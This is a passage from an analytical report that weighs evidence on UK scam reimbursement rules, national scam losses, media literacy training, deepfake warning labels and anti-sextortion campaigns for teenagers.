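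Some of the fraud probably moved to payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses on scam payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rules came in.

Whether the policy was worth its cost depends largely on how much fraud it displaced. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then adds £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported. If the rules also caused the whole £39 million rise in payments abroad, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits exceeded the costs, because fraud would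 probably have grown without the policy as scammers adopted AI. This is plausible, but the evaluation could not measure it. The totals also exclude the value of reduced distress, although Frontier Economics estimates that almost 30,000 fewer people a year suffer lasting emotional effects from a scam.

### Losses in the United Kingdom, Singapore and Australia

National figures for 2025 from UK Finance, the Singapore Police Force (*Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*) and Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre (*Targeting scams*, 2026) don't show a general fall in losses.

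| Country | Reported losses, 2024 | Reported losses, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (APP fraud only) | £484.0 million | £576.4 million | +19% |
| Singapore | S$1,112.4 million | S$913.1 million | −17.9% |
| Australia | A$2.03 billion | A$2.18 billion | +7.8% |

The British increase differs from the 21% fall that Frontier Economics found mostly because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam in the year when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money left the victim's account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the repayment rules took effect. The delay explains less of the record losses to purchase scams, since a buyer soon notices that nothing has arrived. Frontier Economics also found that small purchase scams became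 more common again in spring and summer 2025.

Attempts may also have grown faster than losses. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. If that held for the whole country, a 19% rise in losses would mean scammers took about a quarter less money per attempt. This estimate is rough because it relies on one company's count and ignores the reporting delay.

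Singapore's scam losses fell by S$199.3 million in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Four cases alone accounted for more than that amount in 2024, with losses of S$237.9 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). However, the number of cases also fell by 27.6% in 2025, which a few huge losses can't explain. In the first half of 2026, cases fell a further 14.4% and losses 17.9%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The median loss fell by about a fifth, to S$1,350.

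How much of this the banks achieved is hard to determine, because over the same period Singapore also shut down tens of thousands of scammers' phone lines and WhatsApp accounts, limited how many SIM cards a person can hold, gave orders to Apple, Google and Meta, and sentenced some offenders to caning. Some scammers also avoid bank transfers. According to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026), police counted at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims handed over gold bars, which are harder to trace. Police still saw scammers collecting cash and valuables in person in the first half of 2026.

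Australia's scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024 without compulsory repayment of victims. Parliament later passed a law requiring banks, phone companies and online platforms to act against scams, but the government had not applied it to those industries when the 2025 figures came out in March 2026. Phone companies, which already had to block scam calls under an industry code, reported blocking more than 490 million in 2025, a measure that works equally well whether the caller's voice is real or cloned.

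The rise in 2025 is hard to interpret because the reporting changed. Australia's financial regulator introduced a simpler online form, which may have brought in more complaints, and the banks' data exchange stopped disclosing which banks its figures include. Losses to investment scams fell by 11.4%, while losses outside the five costliest categories rose by half. In the first quarter of 2026, losses reported to the government's Scamwatch service were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*.

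### Delay, paternalism and carelessness

Nearly all payments are legitimate, so even an accurate system will mostly delay legitimate payments. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is a scam, and that a bank's software catches 60% of scams but also flags one legitimate payment in 200. Out of a million payments, it will stop 60 scams and delay about 5,000 legitimate payments, or 83 for every scam stopped. If each delay wastes half an hour, stopping one scam takes up about 42 hours of other customers' time. That is more reasonable to protect someone's life savings than a £50 purchase, so banks have reason to hold mainly large or unusual payments. British firms seem to be doing roughly this. Frontier Economics found extra friction mainly on riskier payments, such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and use of the instant-payment network kept growing.

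Holding a payment is also paternalistic, because the bank overrides an adult's decision about her own money. The case for a short delay is fairly convincing. A woman who believes that her grandson is in jail is deciding on false information, often after the caller has forbidden her to consult anyone, and a phone call from the bank lets her decide again with better information. The case is weaker when a customer has heard the warning, thought about it for two days and still wants to invest. Banks disagree about who needs protecting. After the repayment rules began, British firms classed from 2% to 38% of claimants as vulnerable. Some of the protection also depends on sharing personal information. In 2025, police sent payment firms 741 notices about people whose circumstances might make them easier to defraud.

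Economists would expect some people to become careless if they know that their bank will repay them. The PSR (2026) sees no sign of this, because firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months. But that figure is a poor measure of how careful people are, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. A stronger reason to doubt that the policy has made people careless is that only 24% of consumers knew about it in January 2025. Its effect has therefore not been properly tested, and carelessness could grow as more people learn about it. People still have reasons to be careful, since victims may lose the first £100, and 85% of those surveyed for the regulator reported long-term effects from the scam.

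A related worry is that the wrong companies pay for fraud losses. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP fraud cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text message, yet only payment firms have to compensate victims. UK Finance represents banks and wants other companies to share their costs, but its argument has force because a social media company that earns money from a scam advertisement has less reason to remove it if someone else covers the losses. When UK Finance shared fraud intelligence with one major platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. Removing these advertisements also protects people who would have ignored every warning from their bank.

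## Media literacy lessons and deepfakes

A bank can stop a payment after a scammer has fooled the customer, but usually no one can step in after disinformation has fooled a viewer. Much of the defence therefore depends on viewers themselves, and media literacy lessons are meant to prepare them. In the best trial so far, a school course lasting several months improved students' judgment of health claims and political news. The evidence for short lessons is weaker, and some seem mainly to make people suspicious of everything, including true reports.

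### Flaws, sources and manipulation

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). Media literacy courses teach at least three skills that might help people judge such a picture: spotting visual flaws, checking the source and recognizing manipulation.

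Lessons on visual flaws describe the mistakes image generators tend to make. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) told people to look for merged or missing fingers, skin and hair that look too perfect, objects that could not work, physically impossible shadows, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. Better generators will probably make this skill obsolete first, because developers want to fix every fault on the list. Someone who has learned to count fingers may even trust a good fake more because it shows the right number.

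Checking the source means finding out who posted an item, whether reliable outlets report the same thing, and whether the picture has appeared before. This works equally well no matter how realistic the picture looks. It also catches real footage with a false caption, which a search for AI flaws would miss. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler point out in *Beyond Credibility* that such older forms of visual disinformation are more common than deepfakes.

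Geissler and colleagues note that a reverse image search takes time and that people have to repeat it for every suspicious picture. Searching can also backfire. Kamali and colleagues cite work by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which looking up false stories online could make people more likely to believe them. Kamali and colleagues also report that Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' discernment by 26.5%, but that the effect did not last.

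Prebunking, also called inoculation, shows people a weakened example of a manipulation technique, such as frightening language or blaming a minority for a problem, and explains how it works before they encounter it for real. These lessons remain useful as AI generators improve, because the techniques are the same in a typed message and a flawless video. But prebunking doesn't teach people how to tell whether a particular picture is real. The picture of the Lancaster bridge could mislead people without any manipulative language, so only the other two skills would have helped much.

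### A school course in Bihar

Most experiments on media literacy test something that takes a few minutes. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) report what they believe is the first randomized trial of a long classroom course. They recruited about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. About half the villages, chosen at random, got the course. The others got lessons in conversational English, so both groups spent similar amounts of time in class.

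The course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. A state agency offered it as an official course and provided the community libraries where it took place. Teachers covered how biases distort judgment, how to assess sources and verify claims, and how to talk to relatives who share false stories. In one exercise, a student played a child whose parent repeats a false health claim at dinner. Nearly all the examples were about health.

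In the weeks after the last session, interviewers asked the students to rate eight health claims, half of them false. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight in class. Discernment, the gap between how much students believed the true claims and how much they believed the false ones, was 0.32 standard deviations larger in the villages that got the course. The researchers estimate that the program moved the median student from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the control group.

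About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 randomly chosen students. Their gain in judging health claims was still 0.26 standard deviations. Their gain on political stories that had gone viral during India's 2024 election was 0.31, although the course had avoided politics. The students' parents had also become better at judging health claims, by 0.27 standard deviations, perhaps because the students brought home summaries and assignments.

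An earlier Indian trial suggests that the length of the course matters. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of in-person training in an experiment with 1,224 people during the 2019 elections, and Amar and colleagues report that it had no effect. In Bihar, students seemed to need at least two sessions before they improved, although those who kept coming may have been more motivated to begin with.

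The trial is good evidence that schools can teach judgment, but weak evidence about deepfakes. Only 19% of the students used the internet, and the test included claims such as "cow urine cures COVID-19", not AI-made pictures or videos. The course also changed students' behaviour less than their beliefs. It had no overall effect on whether they chose a newspaper over an entertainment magazine, or volunteered to correct false rumours in their community. Boys became more willing to take such steps, but girls did not, which the researchers attribute to local norms about women speaking up in public.

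The course cost about $4.84 per student. Amar and colleagues estimate that this could fall below $1 if public school teachers gave the lessons and one-time costs, such as writing the curriculum, were left out. But they had avoided using those teachers because many were overburdened or often absent, and had selected 50 instructors from 400 applicants, so the cheaper version may achieve less. Chana Schoenberger, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, also reports worries that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want the course in schools, and that it does not reach adults who have left school.

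### Better judgment or more suspicion

Reduced belief in fakes doesn't by itself show that a lesson made people better at telling true from false. The lesson may instead have made them more likely to call anything false, which psychologists call a shift in response bias.

Suppose that someone sees 1,000 items, of which 100 are fake, before and after a lesson:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 60 of 100 (60%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
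| True items wrongly flagged | 180 of 900 (20%) | 315 of 900 (35%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 40 points | 40 points |
| Total mistakes | 220 | 340 |

The lesson made the person more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. It raised the share of fakes flagged from 60% to 75%, but it also raised the share of true items flagged by 15 points. Because true items outnumber fakes by nine to one, the extra suspicion leads to 120 more mistakes. A researcher who tested only fakes would miss this and report that the lesson worked. A test with equal numbers of true and fake items would also miss the increase in mistakes, since the share of correct answers would stay at 70%.

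Signal detection theory, which engineers first used to analyze radar, offers a more careful way to separate the two changes. It measures the ability to tell true from false as

d′ = Z(share of fakes flagged) − Z(share of true items flagged),

where Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. In the example, d′ is about 1.1 both before and after the lesson. A second number, the criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two Z values. It falls from 0.29 to −0.14, which means that the person used to lean towards "true" when in doubt and now leans towards "fake".

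The simple gap between the two rates can also mislead. Philip Higham of the University of Southampton argues that researchers who compare average ratings of true and false items can mistake a shift in bias for better discernment. For example, a trusting person might flag 29% of fakes and 5% of true items, a gap of 24 points. If she only becomes more suspicious and flags 60% and 20%, the gap grows to 40 points, but d′ stays at about 1.1.

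This could account for some of the gain in Bihar. The true claims in the health test included "smoking causes lung cancer" and "handwashing prevents infections", which nearly every student already believed. A student who had grown suspicious of everything would probably still accept those and reject the claim about cow urine. Just after the course, students rated true claims as slightly less accurate than the control group did, though after four months the difference was no longer detectable.

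Amar and colleagues argue that a little extra doubt is an acceptable side effect in Bihar, where people trust almost everything they hear. In their control group, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. The argument is convincing for Bihar, but less so for countries where most of the news people see is accurate.

### The dispute over prebunking

In 2023, psychologists reanalyzed five studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, two online games meant to inoculate players against misinformation. They found that the games made players more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true news from fake when the items were comparable.

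A larger analysis then reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (van der Linden, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier criticism.

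But another team pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved discernment. Both made people more likely to judge information false. This analysis is weaker on prebunking than its size suggests, because only about 4,200 participants had received any inoculation, while almost 7,900 had received media literacy training. On balance, prebunking probably improves judgment somewhat, but the evidence that short media literacy lessons do so is weaker. Geissler and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations for media literacy training, but that average can include added suspicion if the original studies did not separate it from discernment.

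The best-known warning about added suspicion comes from experiments in 2022 with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two social media posts that contained a fact-check, media literacy tips or news about misinformation, then rated two false statements and three true ones. In the United States and Poland, many of the posts reduced belief in the false statements, but many also reduced belief in the true ones. The researchers argued that even a small rise in doubt could do more harm than good, because most people see far more accurate news than misinformation. The example with 1,000 items follows the same reasoning.

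The detailed results are less damning for media literacy than this summary suggests. Standard tips on spotting misinformation did not significantly reduce belief in true statements in either country. Tips on spotting partisan bias did reduce it in both, although the researchers had designed them to avoid this problem. Neither set of tips significantly improved discernment. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had gone, including the harmful ones. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a brief post helps much, but they don't show that a course of several months would leave people cynical.

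Other research supports the worry about excessive doubt. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues concluded that people are quite good at telling true from false information, and that bias more often makes them doubt something true than believe something false. If so, a lesson that only makes people more doubtful would worsen the more common mistake.

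### Training people to spot AI-made images

Training on AI-made faces can make people better at telling fake from real and still increase their total number of mistakes. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose results Kamali and colleagues summarize, tried two kinds of training, one that pointed out visible flaws and one that showed how software generates faces. Participants became almost 20 percentage points better at recognizing fake faces but 5 points worse at recognizing real ones. In a set of 1,000 pictures that includes 100 fakes, they would catch about 20 more fakes and wrongly reject 45 more real photographs. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how common fakes are and which mistake does more harm.

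Geissler and colleagues avoided this trade-off. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons: a written list of flaws, the same list with pictures, a game of finding the flaws, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. Everyone then judged ten AI-made images and five real ones. The lessons made people up to 13 points better at recognizing the AI-made images, without reducing their trust in the real ones. But the participants knew that some of the images were fake, and most people scrolling through a feed aren't thinking about that possibility.

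In 2024, Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real before the lesson and another 40 after it. The researchers varied which set came first, so that both trained and untrained analysts judged every image. They report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts became better at recognizing real images.

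The study's own regression results imply a smaller gain than the published 9 points. Untrained analysts judged 72% of the first set of images and 68% of the second correctly, compared with 78% and 73% for trained analysts, so the lesson added 5 or 6 points on the same images. The 9-point figure is the improvement in one group minus the improvement in the other, which in this design measures how much easier one set of images was. Comparing trained and untrained analysts on each type of image gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-made images and 3 on real ones. The lesson does seem to have worked. In the study's separate signal detection analysis, d′, which measures how well people tell real images from fake ones, rose by 0.36, with no significant change in bias toward either answer.

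These lessons are also specific to the image generators available when they were made. Kamali and colleagues used examples from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and tested the analysts immediately afterwards. Nobody knows how much the same half-hour lesson would help against the image generators of late 2026. Teachers have to keep replacing the examples of visual flaws, so these lessons need more updates than lessons on checking sources.

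People already seem to know that their eyes are unreliable. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), two groups tried to tell AI-made images from real ones. Of the group shown everyday scenes, 70% said they tend to assume an image is AI-made when they can't decide, as did 89% of the group shown more unusual scenes. Yet the second group recognized only 40% of the AI-made images. They must have felt sure that many of the fakes were real, so their general suspicion gave them little protection.

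Deepfakes are even harder to spot in video. In the warning-label test described earlier, 21.6% of viewers spotted the deepfake, but they were choosing from five videos, so random guessing would have done about as well (Hedrih, 2024, *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*). Viewers who saw only real videos were almost as likely to report something odd as those whose set included a deepfake.

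### Fakes that persuade people who know they are fake

If people can't recognize a deepfake, a platform can label it for them. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on this idea by requiring people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether viewers disregard a video after being told it is fake (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026).

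In the first two experiments, American participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants saw a deepfake, and others saw a real recording of an actor. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty because of the video.

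| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

When background noise hid the confession to bribery, only 10.4% of viewers judged the official guilty. Compared with that baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. That is a considerable benefit for one sentence of text, but it still leaves many viewers thinking an innocent official took a bribe.

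Warnings can be wrong, so it is reasonable for a deepfake to keep some influence after one. A viewer who thinks there is a one in four chance that the warning is mistaken should give the confession some weight. But doubt about the warning can't fully explain the remaining influence, because in each experiment, about half of the participants who were warned and agreed that the deepfake was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

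The fictional setting may explain more. People who watch a crime film call a character guilty although they know an actor is playing him, and some participants may also have been answering about the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out. Each percentage in the table also comes from a small group of 34 to 60 people.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning made viewers less likely to think the politician was guilty, but they still suspected him more than people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover also described the witness as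 a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover cut the deepfake's effect by only about half.

The researchers suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. If the witness is fake, nobody knows who was driving, so people go on using the only answer they have. A correction might therefore work better if it also explained what really happened, but often nobody knows that yet. For a fake confession, it may help to show that the person was somewhere else at the time.

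Labels can also damage trust in real videos. In the bribery experiment, the general warning made people less willing to rely on both videos, though no more likely to think either was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. Falsely labeling the real confession as a deepfake cut the share who judged the official guilty from about 90% to 66%. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by claiming the video is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". This hurts journalists and witnesses with genuine recordings, and anyone harmed by what the recordings show.

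### Votes, violence and lost money

None of these trials measured whether a lesson or a label changed how people voted, prevented violence or saved anyone money. Amar and colleagues wanted to track whether students got vaccinated but could not get the records. Geissler and colleagues asked people whether they would share an image, which is closer to behaviour than a judgment of accuracy but is still a survey answer.

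*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes an experiment in which homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals reduced people's stated intention to vote for the targeted politician by up to 20%. The deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same story in plain text. If text works about as well, a lesson limited to spotting deepfakes would leave people exposed to much of the same harm. In a follow-up, the researchers found no measurable change remaining in the beliefs or memories of participants who had been told the truth. But *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that fact-checks did not fully restore a politician's support.

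Even if media literacy lessons reduced the effect of deepfakes on votes, the reduction would be very hard to detect. If a deepfake reached 20% of voters, 30% of those believed it, and 5% of the believers changed their vote, it would shift 0.3% of all votes. A course that reduced belief in the fake by a fifth would prevent 0.06% of votes from changing, or six in every 10,000. No realistic trial could measure such a small difference, although a difference of that size could decide a very close election.

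Health would be easier to study. Researchers could repeat the Bihar course with an agreement to use vaccination or clinic records, and compare villages that got the course with villages that did not. They could also show some students AI-made videos of the same false claims, to test whether learning from spoken examples protects them against a convincing fake.

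## Sextortion campaigns that tell victims they are not to blame

Media literacy lessons prepare people who might see a fake, but a sextortion victim fears what other people will see and think. Campaigns against sextortion try to change what a teenager does once he is threatened. They tell him that the crime is not his fault, and that he should ask for help and not pay. The advice suits the way this blackmail works, but nobody has yet shown that a campaign reduced payments, self-harm or suicide.

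### How the blackmail works

To extort money from a boy, a gang member usually poses as a girl on social media, flirts with him and asks for a nude picture. Once he sends one, the gang member demands money and threatens to show the picture to his family and classmates. *Sextortion* (Ray and Henry, 2024) reviewed 24 studies, one of which analyzed 478 cases from a Reddit forum for victims. The blackmailers often made contact on Instagram and then moved the conversation to Snapchat, and victims who paid often faced demands for more money.

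Britain's National Crime Agency (2025) reports that some gangs go from first contact to blackmail in under an hour. In 2022, 17-year-old Jordan DeMay of Michigan sent his blackmailers $300, and they asked for more. He took his own life within hours of becoming their target, according to Central Florida Public Media's *FBI director urges Nigeria to do more* (2024). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States, describes another teenager who died two hours after the first demand. At that speed, a parent or helpline can only step in if the victim already knows to contact them.

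The blackmailers rely on shame. A scammer called Ola, quoted by SaharaReporters (2025), said that boys in Western countries make good targets partly because they are scared of classmates, parents and friends seeing the pictures. Some blackmailers add to the fear by writing serious criminal accusations across the image, according to *Sexually Coerced Extortion* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children from the internet.

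A rough formula shows how shame turns into money:

most the victim would pay = harm he expects from exposure × how far he thinks paying lowers the chance of it

A campaign can try to reduce both a victim's shame about exposure and his belief that paying will prevent it. As an invented example, suppose a boy would give $5,000 to avoid exposure and believes that paying will cut the chance of it from 90% to 10%. He would pay up to $4,000. If he felt half as ashamed, he would pay up to $2,000. If he felt just as ashamed but had learned that paying only cuts the chance to 80%, he would pay no more than $500. Terrified 15-year-olds don't make these calculations, but the example shows how each change could reduce the pressure to pay. The belief that paying works may be easier to change than the shame. NCMEC (2026) tells families that paying rarely stops the blackmail.

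Shame also keeps the victim from telling anyone, so he hears only the blackmailer's account of what will happen next, and nobody can correct it. A former law enforcement officer, writing in Brook's *What Sextortion Offenders Hope Young People Never Hear*, describes a 14-year-old Scout who was targeted at a national Scout gathering and told his father, who was there too. The officer argues that the offender's power begins to collapse at that point. One good outcome doesn't prove this, but it is easy to see why a calm adult would help.

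### Blackmail without a real image

A blackmailer can use AI to turn an ordinary photo from a social media profile into a nude, so someone who has never shared anything intimate can become a victim.

Young people in Britain can report nude images of themselves to Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the children's helpline Childline. It tries to get the images taken down and to block new copies. In 397 reports in 2025, about a fifth of the year's total, young people said that at least some of the imagery was fake, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). There were already 420 such reports in the first half of 2026. These figures depend on what the young people believed or chose to say, and a few may have found it less embarrassing to call a real picture fake. They also include cases without blackmail.

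*Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), a legal study, calls blackmail with fake sexual images "synthetic coercion". The threat works because other people might believe the picture, and it can do harm even if the blackmailer never publishes anything. But a boy who knows he sent nothing has less to confess, so he might find it easier to tell his parents. Nobody seems to have measured whether victims of fake images pay less often or ask for help sooner. If they do, AI would increase the number of attempts while making each one a little less likely to succeed.

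### Who victims tell, and what happens to them

More teenagers say they would tell a parent about sextortion than actually do. *Problematic and Harmful Social Media Use among Adolescents Receiving Intensive Psychiatric Care* (Domoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) surveyed patients aged 13 to 18 in a day program at an American hospital. Of the 51 who answered a question about what they would do if sextorted, 53% said they would tell a parent. Nine of the 51 had been sextorted. None of them had told a parent, four had told a friend, and four had told nobody.

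Nine patients is a small sample, and they may be unusual, because teenagers who told their parents and got help early may have been less likely to end up in psychiatric care. But the studies Ray and Henry reviewed also found that few victims report the crime or seek help, because of shame, fear and a low opinion of the police and the platforms.

The best available figure on self-harm comes from a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse. In *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* (2025), 15% of those who had experienced sextortion as minors said they had harmed themselves in response. The rate was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among others. Respondents judged for themselves whether sextortion had led to their self-harm, and the survey couldn't include victims who had died.

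The victims in Thorn's survey are also a mixed group. More than a third knew the blackmailer in real life, often as a partner or someone from school, and 18% had sent more sexual images because of the threats. The 15% figure therefore doesn't describe boys whom foreign gangs blackmail for money. One in five of the teenagers surveyed reported sextortion, whereas the studies of young people in Ray and Henry's review found between 0.7% and 5%. Some of that gap may be due to a real increase in sextortion, and some to differences in the questions asked.

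Evidence on suicide after sextortion consists of counts of known cases. Dozens of young people have died this way, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*, published in November 2026. Australia's online safety commissioner has linked sextortion to 17 suicides in the state of Victoria alone, the Albany Advertiser reported. NCMEC received more than 86,000 reports of financial sextortion across 2024 and 2025, so the great majority of victims survive. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate, because many victims never report and investigators may miss the connection if the messages are gone. Suicide also usually has more than one cause.

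### The Fearless campaign and the fear of arrest

Fearless, the youth service of the charity Crimestoppers, ran a campaign in Scotland in two phases between November 2024 and March 2025. It first consulted 52 people aged 13 to 20, mostly in group sessions. According to Crimestoppers' *Sextortion Phase 1 & 2 Evaluation*, most had never heard the word "sextortion", though all understood "blackmail". They wrongly thought girls were the most likely victims. Most said they would tell their mother, but they doubted she would know what to do.

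They also disliked earlier campaigns, which one of them called "designed by old people trying to be young". They asked for real people instead of cartoon animals, and for the word "nudes" instead of "intimate images". Social media platforms kept flagging the advertisements for using words such as "nudes" and "blackmail", and the organizers had to deal with this daily.

The participants saw fear of arrest as a bigger barrier to asking for help than embarrassment. Many had attended school lessons in which police officers mainly told them that sending, receiving or sharing nudes is illegal. They concluded that a victim who went to the police would face charges.

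Most participants were imagining a crime that had not happened to them, so the ranking is uncertain. Among the American patients, slightly more named embarrassment as a barrier (73%) than fear of getting in trouble (69%), and "trouble" could also mean trouble with parents. But both groups named the fear of punishment often enough that schools should take it seriously.

Lessons that stress illegality also tell students little they don't already know. In the IWF's survey for a different campaign, about 90% of respondents agreed that they knew it was illegal for children to send each other explicit photos, although they had just looked at material on the subject. Another lesson on the law may deter a few students from sending a picture, but for those who have already sent one, it supports the blackmailer's claim that telling an adult will make things worse. The former officer writing for Brook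 makes the same argument, and says that threatening to take away a child's phone has a similar effect.

Schools can explain the law and add that a victim who reports blackmail will not get into trouble, as Fearless did in its videos for parents. But that promise has to be true. When British police forces shared campaign posts on Instagram, several young people replied with bad experiences. One wrote that the police had threatened to prosecute them after a report of grooming, and that a court later sentenced the man who groomed them to 20 years. Such comments give teenagers who read them next to the slogan a reason not to believe it, even though nobody checked the claims and people with complaints are more likely to comment.

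### What the three campaigns measured

The Fearless advertisements appeared on screens 15.6 million times, and people swiped through to the website 98,338 times, or about once per 160 displays. Scotland has about 5.5 million inhabitants, so many people must have seen them repeatedly. Crimestoppers also gives an "estimated reach" of 1.7 billion for press coverage of the first phase, a number that means very little. Of the several hundred professionals who attended a launch event or webinar, 59 answered a survey afterwards, and 57 of those felt they had learned something. The evaluation doesn't include a survey of young people after the campaign.

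The IWF's Think Before You Share campaign ran for six weeks in the summer of 2024 and addressed the sharing of nudes in general, with sextortion as one of the dangers. To evaluate it, the IWF and its university partners surveyed 573 teenagers and 774 adults in early 2025, nearly all of them from a market research panel. Participants spent up to 15 minutes looking at the campaign material and then rated their agreement with statements about it. Of the teenagers who answered, 89% agreed that the campaign would make them think before sharing images of themselves.

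This shows that teenagers understood and liked the material, but it is very little evidence of what they will do when someone they fancy asks for a picture. There was no control group, and the wording "because of the campaign" suggested the answer. About 29% of the participants said they had seen the campaign the previous summer, so the researchers could have asked a few questions before the viewing session to test whether those people knew more than the rest over six months later.

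The evaluation's one measure of behaviour was the use of Report Remove. Visits were nearly 37% higher during the campaign than in the two months before, and most of the increase seems to have come through the campaign's website. The number of 13- to 15-year-olds who opened the first step of a report rose by 90%. Some of them were probably only curious, but these figures are better evidence than the answers to any of the opinion questions.

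In March 2025, the National Crime Agency ran a month-long campaign telling boys aged 15 to 17 that sextortion is "never their fault". In a survey the agency commissioned before the launch, 73% of boys did not know how to report sextortion and 74% did not see a request for nudes as a warning sign. Repeating the survey with a similar group after the campaign would have been cheap and would have shown whether those figures had changed, but no such follow-up seems to be public.

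| Campaign | Reach | Opinion or knowledge | Reporting | Payment or injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearless | 15.6 million displays | 59 professionals, afterwards | Not measured | Not measured |
| Think Before You Share | 122 million displays | 1,347 people, after viewing the material | Visits to Report Remove | Not measured |
| National Crime Agency | No figure published at launch | Boys, before the campaign only | No result published | No result published |

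### Why a rise in reports is hard to read

Reports of sextortion keep rising. NCMEC received more than 36,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2024, more than 50,000 in 2025, and more than 40,000 by August 2026, a pace that would bring at least 60,000 by the end of the year. In Britain, Report Remove handled 1,894 reports of all kinds in 2025, up 66%, according to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026). It has already received more sextortion reports in 2026 than in all of 2025, and 95% of the 2026 reports involve boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

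Reports of sextortion can rise because more victims come forward or because there are more victims. If the share who report grew from 10% to 14%, reports would rise by 40% with no more victims, and the campaigns would deserve praise. But reports would also rise by 40% if there were 40% more victims and the same share reported, which would be no progress. Childline's director, Shaun Friel, said he had "mixed feelings" about the British figures for this reason.

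Some evidence suggests that the crime itself is growing. Most of NCMEC's reports come from technology companies, so a campaign that encourages teenagers to speak up is unlikely to explain an increase in them. Among the reports in which Report Remove's analysts confirmed illegal imagery, the share involving sextortion rose from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. If the service had merely become better known, that share should have stayed about the same, unless the publicity mainly reached victims of sextortion. That is possible, because several campaigns were aimed at boys who were being sextorted.

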